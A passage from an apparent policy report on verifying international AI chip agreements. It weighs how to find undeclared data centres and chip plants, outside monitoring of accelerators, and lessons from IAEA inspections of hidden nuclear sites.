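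The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. A cluster that recommends videos can do other work at night, so BIS would need some way to check what it was doing. An exemption for inference chips creates the same difficulty.

The early evidence on the rule's effects comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis. It has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and keep running finished models abroad. Little more than two weeks after the rule, a delay could simply mean that customers are waiting for a licence. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

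BIS could adapt this approach to a mandate by refusing new chips to any data centre that runs unequipped ones. A Malaysian operator with Huawei Ascend chips would then have to choose between keeping them and buying Nvidia's next generation. An operator that uses only Ascend chips would have little to lose, so the threat would work best on data centres that already depend on American chips.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

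Regulators can enforce a rule for data centres only at the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems and compare how eight proposals deal with them. The table shows how many kinds of measure they found for each sub-problem.

| Sub-problem | Solved when | Kinds of measure | Proposals with at least one |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Preventing escape from control | no monitored data centre breaks the agreement | 15 | 8 of 8 |
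| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | every new chip that matters goes to a monitored data centre | 11 | 8 of 8 |
| Detecting hidden capacity | inspectors have found every existing chip that matters | 8 | 6 of 8 |

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, six include satellite surveillance, and only four include monitoring devices outside the chip. Only Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would move chips into monitored facilities, or restrict cloud access for countries that don't join.

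Koopmanschap and Barten then consider what happens as a violation requires less computing power. More sites need monitoring, so preventing escape gets more expensive, but it remains possible because inspectors already know where the chips are and can have the power cut if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Preventing acquisition also remains possible while a handful of companies make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines. Detecting hidden capacity fails first, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more buildings to check.

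The best visible clue is the cooling equipment:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | no direct estimate |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

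A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and looks ordinary from the outside.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

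In its data-centre survey, Epoch AI located the buildings that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite images, so the other 85 percent aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI could trace most of the chips to an owner, but an inspector who knows only that a company owns 50,000 chips doesn't know which building to visit.

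Electricity records are a useful second check but not a decisive one, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly constant power, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An AI cluster could pass for one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

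These limits are well above those that proposed agreements would need to enforce. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence at $10^{17}$ operations per second (roughly 100 H100s), and Aguirre would require one at $10^{18}$ (roughly 1,000 H100s). The November 2026 rule starts at about 758 H100s. A satellite would probably miss a site just above any of these thresholds.

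Unequipped chips may be somewhat easier to find than these figures imply, because many of them use more electricity for the same computing power. Based on estimates of how much power Huawei's systems use, a 10-megawatt site could run only enough Ascend 910Cs to match about 5,600 H100s, or enough 950DTs to match about 3,100.

Uncertified makers also undermine one of Koopmanschap and Barten's more hopeful points. They argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. While SMIC stays outside a mandate, new chips can keep arriving at undeclared sites, and the search never ends. (The same problem at the factory, an undeclared chip plant, is harder to create because a plant is much larger and needs rarer equipment.)

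### Monitoring accelerators from the outside

A data centre with Huawei Ascend accelerators doesn't necessarily have to remove them. Inspectors could instead accept monitoring from outside the chip, which needs no help from Huawei or SMIC. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which depends on features built into the chip.

Network taps copy the data passing between accelerators. The operator declares what the cluster was doing, and inspectors rerun a small part of that job on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the data from the rerun doesn't match the copied data, the declaration may be false. Rerunning an Ascend job would be easiest on other Ascends, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Inspectors would therefore need to obtain some Ascends and make sure nobody had tampered with them.

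Power sensors support a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors estimate the total number of operations from the power the chips used and subtract the operations in the declared jobs. Anything left over needs an explanation. For 10,000 Ascend 910Cs working at 30 percent of their peak speed, the total for a year is

$$10{,}000 \times (7.8 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.30 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{25}.$$

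If the estimate from the power readings is 5 percent too low, inspectors will overlook $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, so that error could hide a run almost four times the limit. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that sensors can achieve that accuracy in a working data centre. Power readings alone are therefore better suited to enforcing higher limits or deciding which clusters need a closer look.

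The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these layers is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They also expect that determined states will be able to get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to check a cluster's work from its network traffic.

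Monitoring devices that belong to the building rather than to the accelerators would not raise coverage in the strict sense. They would still give inspectors much of what they want from a feature built into the accelerators, but only at sites the inspectors know about and can enter. A licence lock, by contrast, also stops a chip from working in a hidden building.

### Whether a government that refuses one rule would accept the other

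The chips most likely to lack a required feature are in China, and a government that won't let inspectors into SMIC won't ban SMIC's chips from its own data centres. This objection largely holds for Huawei's domestic sales, because Beijing already tells state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips and is very unlikely to replace them with foreign chips that carry a compulsory meter.

Supporters can reply that the rule would still deny those chips a foreign market. At present Huawei would lose few sales, because it can't make enough accelerators for its customers in China. If Chinese companies make 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and export a tenth of them, a ban in every other country would affect at most 150,000, or about 0.4 percent of the world's new computing power. The export share is a guess, and probably a high one. Chinese customers would buy those chips instead, and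 the chips would still lack the required feature.

The reply becomes stronger if SMIC nears its 2030 goals, which imply about 19 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei would then want customers abroad and might design an equipped version for them, as Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 to meet American limits, though this would improve coverage only for the exported chips. But a rule adopted early would be easier to enforce, because fewer operators would already own Ascends and lobby to keep them.

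Huawei could also rent clusters in China to foreign customers without exporting any chips. A ban on running unequipped chips in Malaysia wouldn't stop a Malaysian company from using them over the internet. The participating countries would have to control rentals as well, perhaps by reversing the November 2026 rule and limiting how much computing power their own companies may rent from data centres with unequipped chips.

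The success of such rules depends heavily on countries that make no accelerators and could buy from either side. The November rule may have made them harder to persuade. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or owned by one. If a Malaysian operator can't get a licence, both the operator and its government have a good reason to turn to Ascends. These countries would more readily accept a ban on unequipped chips if it came with a dependable supply of equipped ones.

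China might also object less to a data-centre rule than to a factory mandate. Inspectors in a chip plant could learn how SMIC achieves its yields, and adding a feature to the die would mean changing Huawei's designs. A network tap or power meter that Chinese engineers had helped to build would require neither plant inspections nor design changes. Beijing might still refuse, because data centres also hold secrets, including AI models and perhaps military work. But a government could reasonably prefer inspectors in a few of its data centres to inspectors in its most advanced chip plants, so refusing a factory mandate would not necessarily mean refusing a data-centre rule.

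## What undeclared nuclear sites teach about undeclared chip plants

The search for hidden data centres would never end if an undeclared plant kept supplying them with unequipped accelerators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its history shows how governments have hidden nuclear plants, who found them and how long the discoveries took.

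We can't estimate the odds of hiding a chip plant from this history, because there are only a few well-documented cases and all of them are sites that somebody eventually found. The cases do show which checks failed and which features gave the sites away. Whether a chip plant shares those features is an engineering question.

### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. In Iraq in the 1980s, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and reported nothing missing.

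Iraq had meanwhile begun a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors didn't visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. The main plant, at Tarmiya, used large electromagnetic machines called calutrons, which the United States had developed in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy parts for centrifuges, the more modern method, but didn't discover the calutrons until 1991.

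Iraq's declaration was mostly correct but badly incomplete. A declaration is correct if what it states is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA (2026) still uses both terms in its resolutions on Iran.

Suppose a chip company declares a plant that makes 420,000 good dies a year, and inspectors account for every one. If the company also has an undeclared plant making another 100,000, inspectors won't find it in the first plant's records. Better checks on wafers, yields and scrap at certified foundries would make declarations more correct but do little to make them complete.

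### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country signs separately. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the agreement aims to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

Besides its nuclear material, a country with a protocol must declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, relevant research and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also declare where companies make key equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and report exports of that equipment every quarter. If workshops have made 5,000 rotor tubes and the declared plants hold only 3,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 2,000.

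Inspectors can also visit more places. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. Iraq exploited the earlier lack of access to such buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment or restrict the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer their questions. Chipmakers would want the same right.

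Environmental sampling is probably the IAEA's most powerful technique. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the uranium in single particles. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, so a particle with 60 percent U-235 must have come from an enrichment plant. Particles also last for years. In 2020, after a long dispute, Iran let inspectors into two sites of concern. Samples from both contained processed uranium, although the suspected work had ended about 17 years earlier.

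If all this information is consistent, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, which is that *all* nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. For a country without a protocol, it normally concludes this only about *declared* material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements in force. The conclusion is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, since nobody can inspect every building in a country.

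The protocol can also prompt a government to admit to undeclared nuclear work. South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000.

### Which countries have accepted it

The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia have joined since, bringing the total to at least 146. The other six are India and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China. Their protocols give inspectors much narrower rights.

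The IAEA has never had to search the United States or China for a secret weapons plant, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both have nuclear weapons. Under an agreement on AI accelerators, however, they would be the two most important countries to inspect.

Another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. They included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria, which signed in 2018, hadn't done so either.

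Brazil objects on principle to making a voluntary agreement the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. It also wants to keep others from copying its centrifuge design, so in 2004 it put screens around the machines during inspections. SMIC would have a similar reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its production lines, even if it were making only what it had declared.

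### How four secret sites came to light

The table gives the time from the start of work until the IAEA or the public learned of each site. Intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | about 1982 | 1991 | about 9 years | a defector, American satellites and post-war inspectors |
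| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | 2002 | about 2 years | Iranian dissidents |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or earlier | 2009 | at least 3 years | American, British and French intelligence |

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors far wider powers than they had ever had, but a team that visited Tarmiya in May 1991 didn't recognise what the plant was for. In June, inspectors used US intelligence to catch up with a convoy of trucks, and photographed the calutron magnets on board while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

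An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz at a press conference in August 2002, though American intelligence probably already knew about it. Iran could argue that it was not yet required to report the plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule normally required a country to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule requires notice as soon as the government decides to build. A chip agreement should copy the revised rule, because under the old one a company could spend two or three years building and equipping a plant before telling anyone.

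Syria hid the Al Kibar reactor inside a plain, box-shaped building without cooling towers, which made it hard to recognize in satellite images. Israel reportedly identified it from photographs copied from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed it in September 2007. Aarne and Petrie cite this operation as an example of intelligence agencies helping the IAEA find undeclared sites, but it is an awkward example because Israel destroyed the reactor without telling the IAEA. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up another building, though the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium.

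Iran dug Fordow into a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, probably because it had learned that the American, British and French leaders knew about it. Those leaders revealed the plant a few days later.

Routine inspections didn't expose any of the four sites. Satellites were most useful once somebody had a reason to look at a particular building. The table can't include sites that nobody has found, so the average time a site stays hidden could be longer than these cases suggest.

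Intelligence can also be wrong. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor at Kumchang-ri. An American team visited the following year with North Korea's permission and found empty tunnels. A chip agreement would need similar visits to resolve false alarms, because many large buildings with heavy air-handling equipment have nothing to do with AI.

### Iran since 2021

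Inspectors can quickly lose their knowledge of a country's nuclear program, as they did in Iran. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. The IAEA therefore can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, or give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities.

Inspectors still visited Iran's declared plants until Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to weapons grade, but it doesn't know where that uranium is now. In June 2026, IAEA chief Grossi said that a new interim agreement between the United States and Iran required inspections (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Two days earlier, an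 Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that Iran had no plans to allow inspections. By November, inspectors had spent another quarter visiting only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

The plant that worries the IAEA most is one that Iran has declared but inspectors have never seen. Iran told the agency about the new enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where it was.

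Iran says the attacks made normal inspections impossible. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, as arguing that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim. That doesn't explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of most of its undamaged sites. But the fear of attack would also affect a chip agreement, because a chip plant is fragile and takes years to replace, and a government that expected an attack would not want to hand over the plant's floor plan.

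### Whether a chip plant could stay hidden

A secret plant wouldn't need to be as big as SMIC's to matter. Suppose it processed 5,000 wafers a month and got as many Ascend 950s from each wafer as SMIC might, about 25, each half as fast as an H100. In a year it would make

$$5{,}000 \times 12 \times 25 \times 0.5 = 750{,}000$$

About 750,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 2 percent of estimated world production in 2026, so they would hardly change global coverage. But they would be enough for 75 clusters of 10,000 each, which would be a disaster for a treaty that limits large training runs.

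Size alone doesn't rule out a hidden chip plant. TSMC's Fab 18 was designed with about 160,000 square metres of cleanroom for a million wafers a year. At the same ratio, a plant making 60,000 wafers a year would need about 10,000 square metres. A real plant would need more, because it must have at least one of every machine, plus space for pumps, chemicals and air handling. The underground halls at Natanz cover more than 50,000 square metres.

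If each wafer takes roughly 2 megawatt-hours, the plant would draw about 14 megawatts, which is a lot for an office block but ordinary for a factory. It might use 10 cubic metres of water per wafer, or 1,700 a day, about what 11,000 people use at home. Neither the power use nor the water use would stand out in an industrial city. Running a year's output of accelerators would take about 2,400 megawatts, so the data centres would be harder to hide than the plant, unless their owner spread the chips over many small sites.

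**Staff.** The plant would probably need about a thousand people, many of them experienced engineers whose absence former colleagues might notice. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews could help check claims about chip production. Iraq's nuclear programme, however, employed thousands of people and stayed secret for about nine years. Unlike Iraq's calutron plant, a chip plant might also rely on visiting engineers from foreign toolmakers.

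A chip plant releases nothing as revealing as a particle of enriched uranium. Chipmaking releases fluorine-based gases, but so does making display panels, and a plant that makes older types of chips for cars uses many of the same chemicals as one that makes accelerators. The chips themselves are the best evidence. A teardown can identify the process that made a die, as it did with TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators, but only if somebody obtains a chip. A government could prevent that for years by keeping every chip in its own secret data centres.

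The easiest place to hide advanced chip production may be a plant that inspectors already know about. A company could declare a factory for mature chips and run a small advanced line inside, much as Iraq used undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Both lines would use many of the same kinds of machines. Short-notice access would help, because inspectors could ask to see any room in the factory and take a few wafers to measure the transistors.

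Time favours the builder. If a plant took three years to build and stayed hidden for six, like Al Kibar, it would have three years to produce chips. That would be 2.25 million H100-equivalents, if its yields were good from the start and it could get enough memory. (Memory might be the harder problem, and buying it would create another chance of discovery.)

### Tracking the machines

The strongest reason to doubt that a chip plant could be kept secret is the equipment it would need. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV lithography machines, and it hasn't been allowed to sell them to China. A plant without them would need immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses. ASML and Nikon of Japan make nearly all of these. Each machine weighs many tonnes, has a serial number and needs regular maintenance.

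However, a small plant might need very few of them. If each wafer goes through an immersion machine 40 times, and a machine can handle 4,000 wafers a day, the 5,000-wafer plant needs

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 40}{4{,}000 \times 30} \approx 1.7$$

machines, so two would be enough. (The inputs are round numbers, and the plant would also need perhaps a couple of hundred machines of other types.) The IAEA sets its inspection goals around the amount of material needed for one bomb, such as 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. An inspector tracking lithography machines would have to notice if two went missing in a country that has bought hundreds.

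Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip plants and of some types of manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would visit plants at random to look for unregistered AI chips on the production lines. They would also check that each registered machine was still working on its declared line at its declared plant. For plants that make guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the machines so that they cannot print a new design until an international representative approves it. Extending that lock to every advanced lithography machine would be a much larger project, but it would make a stolen machine less useful.

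A register would start with gaps, because Chinese companies already own many machines that no international inspector has counted. Iran's centrifuges show how hard it is to rebuild such a count after years without access. A register would also have to keep up with new suppliers. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran through a private network that used workshops in several countries. An immersion lithography machine is far harder to copy than a centrifuge, and no workshop could make one. But if Chinese toolmakers learn to build them, future machines might never appear in a foreign company's records, and inspectors would have to visit the toolmakers as well. The Additional Protocol's rule on centrifuge workshops is a direct precedent for such visits.

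### What AI researchers take from the nuclear record

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the most direct use of the comparison. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear agreements. The preparation includes building an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers that governments could extend quickly when they had the will. The history of the Additional Protocol supports this advice, since agreeing on the new powers took six years even though the IAEA already had inspectors and working relationships in dozens of countries when Iraq's programme came to light.

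Scher and Thiergart would focus mostly on tracking chips from the factory, because they consider hidden data centres hard to find and the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are also cautiously optimistic that governments could check compliance with some AI agreements. The supply chain is probably the best place to start, at least while only a few companies make the essential machines.

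Critics think the comparison misleads people about what inspectors can measure. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the London think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued that AI is much harder to contain and monitor than nuclear material. This objection is strong against tracking software, which anyone can copy, but weaker against tracking chip plants and lithography machines, which can't be sent over the internet. It does apply to detecting past production, because chipmaking leaves no comparable trace. IAEA inspectors can wipe a wall and learn that somebody enriched uranium in the room years ago, while a chip inspector has to arrive when the machines or wafers are still there.

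### A known plant that inspectors can't enter

SMIC's plants pose a different problem, because their locations are public but no agreement lets international inspectors in. The Additional Protocol doesn't solve this problem for nuclear plants either, because it binds only countries that accept it. Israel's Dimona reactor has been publicly known for decades, yet the IAEA has no right to inspect it.

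If China joined an agreement and then refused an inspection, other members could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note a precedent for this in nuclear agreements. That inference can't be drawn about SMIC today, because China hasn't promised anyone an inspection. Aarne and Petrie accept that their technology could not stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the protections out.

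Even when a country has made a promise, enforcement can be slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but, according to the UK government (2026), repeatedly delayed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council to give it time to cooperate. The board reported Iran in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with China and Russia among those against. The FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, predicted that neither would support new penalties. A chip agreement that relied on the Security Council would be even weaker against SMIC, because China could veto any penalty.

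Outsiders can still learn something about a plant they can't enter from its electricity consumption. Ansari notes earlier research on using it to check that a chip plant has shut down. This should work fairly well for a complete shutdown, but electricity consumption doesn't show whether a running plant is making phone processors or accelerators.

A better model for SMIC may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the gates and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not routinely see how the factory worked. Inspectors at SMIC's gates could count wafers on their way to a packager while SMIC kept its process and yields secret.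 Wafers would be harder to monitor than missiles, which need a very large truck, because a standard box of 25 wafers, enough for about 625 Ascend 950s, fits in the boot of a car.
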